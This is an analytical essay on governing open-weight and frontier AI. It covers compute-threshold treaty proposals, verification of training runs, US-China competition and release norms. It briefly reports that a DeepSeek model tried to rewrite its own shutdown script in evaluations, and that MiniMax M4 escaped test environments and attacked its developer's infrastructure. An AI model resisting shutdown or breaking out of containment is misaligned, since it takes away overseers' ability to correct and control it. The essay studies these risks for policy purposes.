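The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a full draft treaty that deals directly with released models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft limits training according to the number of arithmetic operations used.

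| Operations in the run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

Any training of a model from before the agreement counts as further training. Scher and colleagues accept that states can't stop people from using weights that developers have already published, but think states can prevent large modifications to those weights.

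The limits would affect some ordinary fine-tuning. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so fine-tuning it with 1% as much would take 4 × 10^22, which would require approval. But a developer could still do substantial training with less compute. Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion parameters for each token, so 10^22 operations would be enough to train it on roughly 16 billion tokens, four times the number Epoch AI estimates for distilling R1 into a smaller model. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. Because the limits apply to single runs, an agreement would need a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

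The draft requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and to keep it where inspectors can visit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, less than the 1.56 TB that Kimi K3's weights take up. Anyone who wanted to hold the whole model in chip memory would therefore need a registered cluster, even if it was a single modern server.

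Smaller models would escape this rule. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 27B would both fit easily on an unregistered cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. In that week, the owner could train Qwen3.8 27B on about 62 billion tokens without telling anyone.

Registration would not reveal most misuse either. Inspectors would be looking for forbidden training and research, and the draft lets owners keep running old models. An inspector might learn that a server was running Kimi K3 without learning that its user was attacking a hospital.

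No clause in the agreement mentions distillation. A developer planning a run above 10^22 operations would have to disclose all its training data and use only approved techniques, so inspectors could notice a large collection of another model's answers. They would have no right to inspect the data for smaller runs. Scher and colleagues also raise the option of barring countries outside the agreement from using models through online services, which would make it harder for those countries to copy the models.

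### The case for covering only the frontier

MIRI's draft covers training well below the frontier. Its limit of 10^24 operations is a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3, an open-weight model from 2024. Frontier-only verification would not cover training at that level unless the resulting model was likely to surpass every released model.

Covering only the frontier makes sense because new dangerous capabilities usually appear there first, and developers who depend on frontier advances slow down when the frontier does. If the fear is losing control of a system more capable than today's, training another model weaker than those already in circulation adds little to the danger.

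Covering only the frontier would also leave far fewer places to inspect, since a frontier training run may take 10,000 chips or more. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s and that the largest ones are hard to hide. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement that would cover the frontier while letting AI development continue. The United States and China would declare every training run above a threshold in advance and allow monitoring, so neither could easily surprise the other. Daley thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that did expect a permanent lead would have little reason to declare its training runs in advance.

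Negotiators would still have to turn "more capable than any released model" into something inspectors can measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so compute is the available substitute. Daley considers compute good enough for now because a large training run uses chips and power that inspectors can detect before the model is finished, but doesn't expect it to remain a good measure permanently.

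### Whether the United States could pace alone

*America First*, a newsletter essay written after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, argues that an agreement with China may be unnecessary if followers depend heavily on frontier models. American officials and companies often warn that China will overtake the United States if the United States slows down, but some of them also attribute Chinese progress to copying American models. If that progress does come from copying, slowing the public American frontier might slow everyone, with no need to negotiate or verify a treaty.

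The essay's author calls the argument speculation and accepts that Chinese developers have invented important techniques. The author proposes testing the argument by measuring how much of each foreign release comes from the public capabilities of American models, which is roughly what dependence means here. If Moonshot and Alibaba are only partly dependent, as the field reports suggest, an American slowdown would slow them less than it slowed American companies.

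Scher and colleagues assume much less dependence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months and then keep advancing. On the *America First* view, it would catch up and then struggle to go much further. The United States would lose most of its lead under a complete halt on either view, and the two differ mostly about what happens after China catches up.

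The essay also suggests that American companies could slow public releases while still improving their models internally. That might preserve their lead, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. But it would do little about the risk of losing control of a dangerous model already running inside a company, and it would give China reason to fear the kind of secret lead that verification is supposed to rule out.

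*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the main American advantage is compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because adding chips speeds up research less than proportionally.

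On that estimate, an American company could halve its research speed and still move about 95% as fast as its Chinese counterpart. The lead would shrink much more slowly than in the earlier examples, where an independent follower matched the frontier's full speed. Copying would make the lead shrink faster. The 1.9 figure is also rough.

Parrack treats a US lead of a few months as unreliable, because China could close much of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying algorithms. Chips are harder to copy. If both countries had the same model, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, whether China had stolen the weights or downloaded them legally. In a contest between states, widely available weights therefore make the number of chips on each side more important, and make it more useful to verify how those chips are being used.

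Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies didn't. Pooling could give a single Chinese national project more chips than any one American company. For example, if the leading Chinese company has a quarter of China's AI compute, an American company with 3.5 times as much as that company would still have less than China's total.

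The compute argument is about competition between states and has little bearing on small-scale misuse. Having nine times as many chips as China could help the United States run more defensive AI, but it does not stop a criminal from renting one server.

### Models that already exist

Inspecting future training won't take GLM-5.3 away from people who have downloaded it. Supporters of frontier-only verification can reply that governments should deal with released models in other ways, and some policy proposals combine verification with such measures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes 23 recommendations to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Besides work on verification, they include using AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and spending $80 million a year on early warning of new pathogens.

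IFP sees restrictions on closed American models as a way to gain time, because it estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail them by around eight months. It expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model with Mythos's capabilities widely by the end of 2026, leaving about four months to prepare. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos's level at building exploits well before that date.

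The weights of models that companies have trained but not released could become public after an agreement starts, through a company's decision or a theft, and inspectors would have no new training run to detect. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, warns that frontier companies are not on track to protect their weights from a determined state. Frontier-only verification would therefore need to track unreleased models too, and would work better if their owners secured them.

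### Improvements that need little training

A released model can also become more dangerous after an agreement begins. MIRI's draft would stop the largest modifications, but the calculations above show how much training it would leave unmonitored. Lower thresholds would catch more of this training, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning from Puri that setting them low enough to block attacks from small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

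MIRI's draft doesn't count better prompting as training, so the draft's thresholds would not apply to it. Daley makes a similar point about reasoning models, which can gain new abilities when they use more computing power for each answer.

Improving a published model probably yields smaller gains than training a much larger one, so a developer trying to pass the frontier would still need a great deal of compute, even if it started from published weights. This eases concerns about loss of control more than concerns about misuse, because a modest improvement could be enough to make an old model useful for a particular attack.

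Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition's technical staff keep testing models, partly to find out whether a new prompting method has made an old model much more capable. If it has, the staff could tighten the thresholds for future training. The warning would also help defenders, but nobody could withdraw the old model.

### Followers outside the agreement

An independent follower could overtake developers that slow down. If its country has joined the agreement, inspectors can start monitoring its training as it nears the frontier. If not, the agreement will have slowed the more cautious developers and let the follower take the lead. Frontier-only verification therefore has to include countries whose developers might reach the frontier later, even if inspectors have nothing to inspect there at first.

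Scher and colleagues expect an agreement between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, and use sanctions against countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway. As a last resort, their draft permits cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. Threatening such attacks would carry serious risks and could work only against projects with large facilities to target.

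### What happens if the frontier stops moving

A major attraction of frontier-only verification is the small number of sites to inspect, but a successful agreement could gradually erode that advantage. Once developers stop advancing, inspectors have what Toner calls a fixed-capability target, which gets cheaper to reach every year, so more sites could reach it.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose training a model better than the best released one takes 10,000 chips when the agreement begins. If algorithms kept improving at that rate and the training time stayed the same, the number of chips needed would fall as follows.

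| Years after the frontier stops | Chips needed | How easily inspectors could find the cluster, by Scher and colleagues' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Probably fairly easily |
| 2 | 1,100 | Unclear |
| 4 | 120 | Probably with difficulty |

If the training run took 100,000 chips at the start, inspectors would have about two more years. Better chips would shorten these times.

This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Such restrictions might slow the decline, but they would be much harder to enforce than limits on large training runs, because a small team can do some of this research with ordinary computers. They would also affect far more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend leading AI conferences.

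A slowdown would cause inspectors less trouble than a halt. Frontier training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and algorithms have added a threefold gain. Together these equal a twelvefold annual increase in compute with unchanged algorithms. Halving that pace on a logarithmic scale would mean about 3.5-fold growth a year. Algorithms alone could provide nearly all of that, so the size of a frontier training run would stay roughly constant. A slowdown would probably affect research on algorithms too, but the calculation suggests that inspectors could keep watching similar sites for much longer than under a halt.

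### The cost of waiting

Every month before an agreement starts, developers release better models that frontier-only verification will never cover. If the verification system takes three years to build and the frontier advances by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the frontier will gain 42 points in that time, nearly twice the gap between Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5.2. Open-weight models would probably reach the same level within months.

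Waiting could also make a narrow agreement insufficient. Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, warn that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training. They consider controlling inference much harder, because inspectors have to distinguish harmful uses of a model from harmless ones.

States could shorten the delay before they can verify limits on new models by starting work on verification sooner. MIRI proposes beginning with measures that need little trust, such as tracking chips and notifying the other side before major training runs, then adding binding limits later. These early steps would not restrict models that have already been released.

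IFP also wants work on verification to start before governments decide whether to slow AI down. It estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology. Its proposals include a consortium of government and industry to develop it, a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify, and a contest in which teams make mock agreements about small clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected. IFP expects that without better technology, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, so an agreement to slow AI could become one to stop it.

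### Lessons and obstacles from arms control

Goldstein's (2026) article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, responds to Anthropic's suggestion in June that a coordinated slowdown would probably be good if it were possible. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build, that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Verification would also have to cover developers worldwide, and a slowdown would depend on controlling the supply of chips. Goldstein adds that China is unlikely to cooperate, and that the American lead in compute may not last because China is determined to erase it.

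Covering only the frontier makes some of these problems easier. Inspectors have fewer developers to watch at any one time, and large clusters are easier to find than small ones. But it doesn't weaken the temptation to cheat, which may be strongest at the frontier. Anthropic's point about concealment still applies, because inspectors can find a large data centre without knowing what is running there.

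Goldstein's doubts about China are reasonable, but *America First* and Parrack's analysis both suggest the United States may have some room to slow down before China agrees. The two governments also have an official dialogue on AI, though this is weak evidence that either would accept inspectors. IFP recommends using the dialogue to develop guidelines and prepare verification measures.

Espionage would be a serious concern even if both countries wanted an agreement. Daley explains that the information that inspectors need to estimate the size of a training run can also reveal how a company works and how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power. If states restrict access to protect these secrets, it is harder to be sure they are complying, and opponents of the agreement can demand more inspections. Verifying only the frontier would involve fewer sites, but those sites would hold the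 most valuable secrets.

Daley describes a similar dispute in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, so that year's treaty left those tests out. The treaty is an encouraging precedent for a partial agreement, but both countries went on testing underground for decades. A frontier-only agreement could similarly push developers towards work it didn't cover, such as making many small improvements to released models.

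Inspectors would also have to act quickly. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. Kimi K3's weights would take about 21 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, while MIRI's draft gives a country up to 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Every member of the governing council must also agree to the inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Each could fall back on its own intelligence agencies, but they too would have to detect the run during training to prevent a release.

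### What frontier-only coverage would achieve

The table applies frontier-only coverage to each of the three aims of verification.

| Aim | What frontier-only coverage still achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting misuse by small groups | Delays capabilities that no existing model has, and can warn defenders before those capabilities spread | Models that developers have already trained or released, improvements from fine-tuning and prompting, and anyone running a model on a few chips |
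| Reassuring rival states | Helps each side see whether the other is training a stronger model, if both register their large clusters | Mass use of existing models, such as thousands of hacking agents, and unreleased models from before the agreement |
| Preventing loss of control | Covers the training most likely to produce a system more capable than today's, at a small number of sites | Developers outside the agreement, automated research that uses existing models, and dangerous training runs that become small enough to hide |

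## Release decisions and the rules proposed for them

How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends partly on whether and when developers publish the weights after training. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. If it had waited a year, or kept the weights and sold access, the lag would have grown even though no one had trained anything different. Release norms are meant to influence this decision.

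### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, at first only through its own service. Within days, officials in Washington were again discussing how to keep American companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings among the options. The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce on files that anyone can download.

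The British and American testing institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after the launch. They found it well behind the best US models at hacking. Moonshot posted the weights on July 27. The institutes had no power to delay the release, and their results gave them little reason to want to. But the episode shows that government testers can examine a model between its launch and the publication of its weights.

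On July 24, American technology companies defended open weights in an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed first. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and more than 200 organisations eventually signed. Anthropic did not sign. Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety to protect its business.

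Amodei replied on July 27, the day Moonshot posted the weights. In his statement for Anthropic, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

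No ban followed. Chris McGuire said on July 31, in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such, and that the concern was about Chinese ones. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou describes a narrower American response that combines bans on government purchasing, technical defences against copying and support for American open-weight models.

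### Where the two sides disagree

Amodei accepts most of the letter's argument about competition, which is that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further and says the greatest single threat to America's lead is policies that hold back its open-weight developers. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

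The letter and Amodei disagree more about defence. The letter says that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that if there were only a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. The evidence on hacking is mixed. Hugging Face defended itself with an open-weight model, but hospitals that are slow to install updates gain little from one. Amodei's argument is stronger for biology, because much of the delay in defence comes from testing, manufacturing and distributing vaccines, which downloading a model does little to speed up.

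The most important disagreement is about how much evidence of danger should justify restricting a release. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants models tested for danger before release. If restrictions wait until harm is clear, they can apply only to later models, because nobody can withdraw one that is already released. Investigators also rarely learn which model an attacker ran privately, so serious harm might never count as demonstrated.

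The signatories can fairly reply that closed models also fail. Attackers used Claude against dozens of organisations in the cases Anthropic disclosed in September. But this is a reason to test closed models too, as Amodei proposes. His plan would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He seems to have the better argument about models near a dangerous level of capability. McGuire thought the risks could become significant once open-weight models reached the level of Mythos, and within weeks of the interview GLM-5.3 came close to that level at building exploits.

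### Why Chinese companies publish weights

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) gives several commercial reasons why Chinese companies release open-weight models. Other Chinese start-ups learned from DeepSeek's success that publishing a strong model attracts investors and staff. Businesses that build on Alibaba's Qwen models may later buy its cloud services. Chinese companies are also short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training their next models. Letting users run the model on their own hardware eases that problem.

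The last reason means tighter chip controls could affect the lag in two ways. They would lengthen it by slowing Chinese training, but they could also shorten it by making it harder for Chinese companies to earn money from closed models, which would give them another reason to publish. If the controls were lifted, these companies might train better models and keep more of them private.

The Chinese government could stop these releases, but Webster concludes that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already watches the platforms anyone would have to use to organise. He finds it more plausible that a cyber threat to Chinese interests would. President Xi's speech in Shanghai on July 17 fits this reading, since he called for openness in one of his four points and for AI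 to stay secure and controllable in the next.

Potkin (2026) reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* on July 7 that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. In May, a panel of Chinese legal experts had proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models could not be published or would have to stay within China.

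On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover models deployed overseas that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licences. The prohibited exports would include the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

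The draft's rules on hacking tools could matter more for the lag. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. If officials decided that these rules cover a general-purpose model, a successor to GLM-5.3 might need a licence before its developer could publish it, while GLM-5.3's existing weights would stay exempt. If they applied the rules only to specialised tools, releases would continue as they are. Either way, the draft makes it easier for Chinese companies to sell access abroad than to hand over the technology. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, although it is not doing so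 now.

### Signs that Chinese developers are holding back

The clearest new policy came from DeepSeek on December 3. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a 12-page document that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its online service, because the download doesn't include them. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and in 12% with them.

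DeepSeek will rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open-weight model in an area gets the lowest rating, L1, and can go through ordinary procedures. L2 covers models that match or beat the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. To publish such a model, DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee. L3 covers models that match the leading closed ones, and for these DeepSeek must also show a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

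These rules might have little effect on DeepSeek's releases for now. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by months, so few would reach L3. GLM-5.3 would probably have been an L2 model for hacking, since it trailed two closed models on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. The company could then have published it with the committee's approval. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. Liu adds that it is unclear whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with profit.

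MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of M4, its new flagship model, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times on December 8. The company will provide those capabilities only to a small group of approved research institutions in China. MiniMax said that M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes, escaped from test environments and attacked the company's own infrastructure.

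This is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer will withhold part of a model for safety reasons, though the protection this gives depends on the method. Users could probably undo trained refusals, but would find it harder to restore knowledge that MiniMax had filtered out of the training data. M4 is an exception so far, since Moonshot published its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November.

### American and European practice

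Amazon published the weights of Ergo on December 1, Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 but keeps its best models closed. These American companies' strongest competitors in open weights are Chinese. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, notes that OpenAI delayed its open-weight release over safety concerns and describes the delay as a possible precedent for testing such models before publication.

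Meta was once the leading American champion of open weights, but it may be moving away from them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that a model, apparently one of Meta's, "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Projects in several countries build national models on other companies' weights and would need another source if Meta stopped publishing its best models. Chinese developers would be an obvious choice, so Meta's caution could increase the influence of less cautious developers.

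The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion parameters per token, so training it would cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, after about 16 trillion tokens. Recent large models have been trained on roughly that many tokens or more, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. European regulators can order a model off the EU market, but that would not remove the copies people already have.

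The United States has treated published weights more leniently. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an export rule from January 2025, since withdrawn, that controlled the weights of powerful closed models and exempted weights that were already public. The Commerce Department explained that the benefits of letting companies publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

### How the proposed rules would affect the lag

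Suppose developer i reaches a capability aᵢ months after the frontier and then keeps the weights private for wᵢ months. The lag is set by whichever developer publishes first:

L = min(aᵢ + wᵢ).

If one follower reaches the capability after four months and another after seven, and both publish immediately, the lag is four months. If defence needs 12 months, exposure lasts eight months. If the first follower waits until month 12 but the second still publishes immediately, the lag rises to seven months and exposure falls to five. If both wait until month 12, there is no exposure. A single follower that refuses to wait therefore limits what the others' restraint can achieve, but does not cancel it unless that follower is as capable as the best of the others.

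As a rough estimate from Raschka's figures, the lag on December 3 would have been 177 days instead of 93 if Chinese developers had withheld every model ahead of Amazon Ergo. If Amazon had withheld Ergo instead, the lag would not have changed.

| Rule | Who proposes or supports it | Effect on the lag | Effect of one holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Brookings, and signatories of the industry letter for most models | Depends on what suits each developer | None, since there is no rule to break |
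| Testing before release | Amodei, CFG; DeepSeek for its own models | Adds days or weeks, and longer if a model fails | Users can get an untested model from the holdout |
| Delay to let defenders prepare | Follows from Toner's adaptation buffer | Adds the length of the delay | The delay ends early, when the holdout catches up |
| Capability limit | A panel of Chinese legal experts; DeepSeek in part | No open-weight version above the limit | The limit fails for anything the holdout can train |
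| Ban on use | Considered by US officials | Little or none | Weights stay available from other countries |

Even without restrictions, the lag may not be short, because companies may still keep their best models private to make money. But the time to prepare would then depend on business decisions that can change quickly. The industry letter does not reject all rules. It opposes "premature restrictions" and accepts that open weights carry distinct risks.

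Testing before release adds little time if the model passes. Its main value is stopping dangerous releases, which it can do only if the tests find the danger. In Japan's tests, GLM-5.3 looked weaker than its predecessor on ExploitBench until the testers changed a few settings. A regulator relying on the first run might have approved the release. A developer testing its own model would have less reason than the Japanese testers to look for what had gone wrong.

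CFG proposes several tiers of openness based on testing, in which developers could publish more capable models as they produce better evidence of safety. It suggests that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds and test methods. To show how uneven voluntary rules can be, CFG points out that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk.

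Delaying the release of weights to give defenders time addresses exposure most directly. The developer could offer the model through a monitored service while defenders use it to find and fix flaws, then publish the weights. Kimi K3's 11-day interval was a very short delay of this kind. DeepSeek's policy includes considering a phased rollout for L2 models, but does not tie the timing to defenders' readiness. Someone would then have to decide when enough defenders had finished their fixes. A fixed period is easier to administer, while a condition such as "after the main browsers have installed fixes" would fit the threat better but could delay a release indefinitely. Rivals could also distil the model during the delay and publish their own copy.

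A capability limit would do more than a delay when defence is very hard, as it may be in biology. The limit would have to be absolute, but several existing rules compare models with each other. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model just below the best open-weight one is rated L1, however dangerous both may be. The American export rule exempted closed models weaker than the best published one. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy, requires protection for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some available open-weight model.

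These comparisons make sense for any single decision, because an attacker could use the stronger model that is already public. But taken together, they let one release loosen the rules for everyone. If a holdout publishes a model slightly better at hacking than DeepSeek's next model, DeepSeek's model drops from L2 to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. Wallace and colleagues warned about this kind of drift when they tested gpt-oss. A fixed limit would keep other developers from following the holdout, although it couldn't withdraw the holdout's model.

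Banning the use of a model barely changes the lag, which depends on when the weights become available. A ban could reduce the developer's income from American customers and perhaps slow its next model. It might also protect companies from hidden flaws in foreign models, which is a different aim from preventing misuse.

### Whether a release norm can be checked

Public posting is the easiest part to verify, because anyone can see when a company publishes weights, and the company usually announces it. No inspector has to enter a data centre. But the breach is complete by the time anyone notices, so other parties can only punish the developer or try to deter the next release. Punishment and deterrence should work better on a company like Moonshot, which needs foreign chips and customers, than on an anonymous group.

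Published weights also let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. Anyone with the hardware can repeat DeepSeek's tests without filters, or try to restore the capabilities that MiniMax restricted in M4. With a closed model, they would need the company's cooperation. DeepSeek plans to state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it published the model, which will give other testers something specific to compare their results with. But these checks, too, come after the release.

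Checking what happens before release is harder. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. CFG observed in 2025 that nobody could verify whether companies followed their own safety frameworks, and that Meta published Llama 4 without a public assessment against its framework. Outside testers with access to the model before release could solve much of this problem. They would still have to confirm that the weights the developer published were the ones they tested, which is straightforward if they keep a digital fingerprint of the file.

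Private transfers and theft leave no public sign. A developer could give weights to its government, a favoured customer or a subsidiary without breaking a norm that covers only publication. MiniMax's plan to share M4's restricted capabilities with selected institutions is a legitimate transfer of this kind, and outsiders have no obvious way to see whether the institutions pass them on. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them online. The leak became known because that person published the files, but a thief who kept them would probably have gone unnoticed. A developer could also break the norm by publishing its weights anonymously and blaming a thief.

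### What a release norm needs from verification

A release norm could work against the threat from small groups for a time without any inspection of training. Only a few developers can currently publish a near-frontier model, they are well known, and their releases are public. If all of them kept a dangerous capability out of their published weights, a small group would have to steal a model that has it, train one, or misuse a closed model. The norm would also start to reduce exposure much sooner than a verification system that takes years to build.

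The norm would become less reliable as training costs fell, because more developers could then break it. Verifying training would identify these potential holdouts before they had anything to publish. Governments could then try to persuade them to join, or at least warn defenders. Amodei says testing has to be global to be effective and include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China has an interest in it too. However, inspectors would have to look for training below the frontier, because a holdout can do harm by reproducing what leading developers have decided not to publish.

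The norm would in turn make verification more useful. If developers don't publish models above a dangerous level of capability, knowing who has trained one comes closer to knowing who can use one, though theft and private transfers could still give others access. The norm would also need limits on distillation, since a developer who rejected it could otherwise copy a closed model and publish the copy.

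A release norm cannot replace verification between rival states and may make verification more necessary. Amodei most fears a model trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military, and no rule about publication would reveal such a model. Open releases currently let American officials directly measure what Chinese developers have built, as they did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. If those developers start keeping their best models private, officials will lose some of that information and will have to get it through testing agreements, inspections or espionage.
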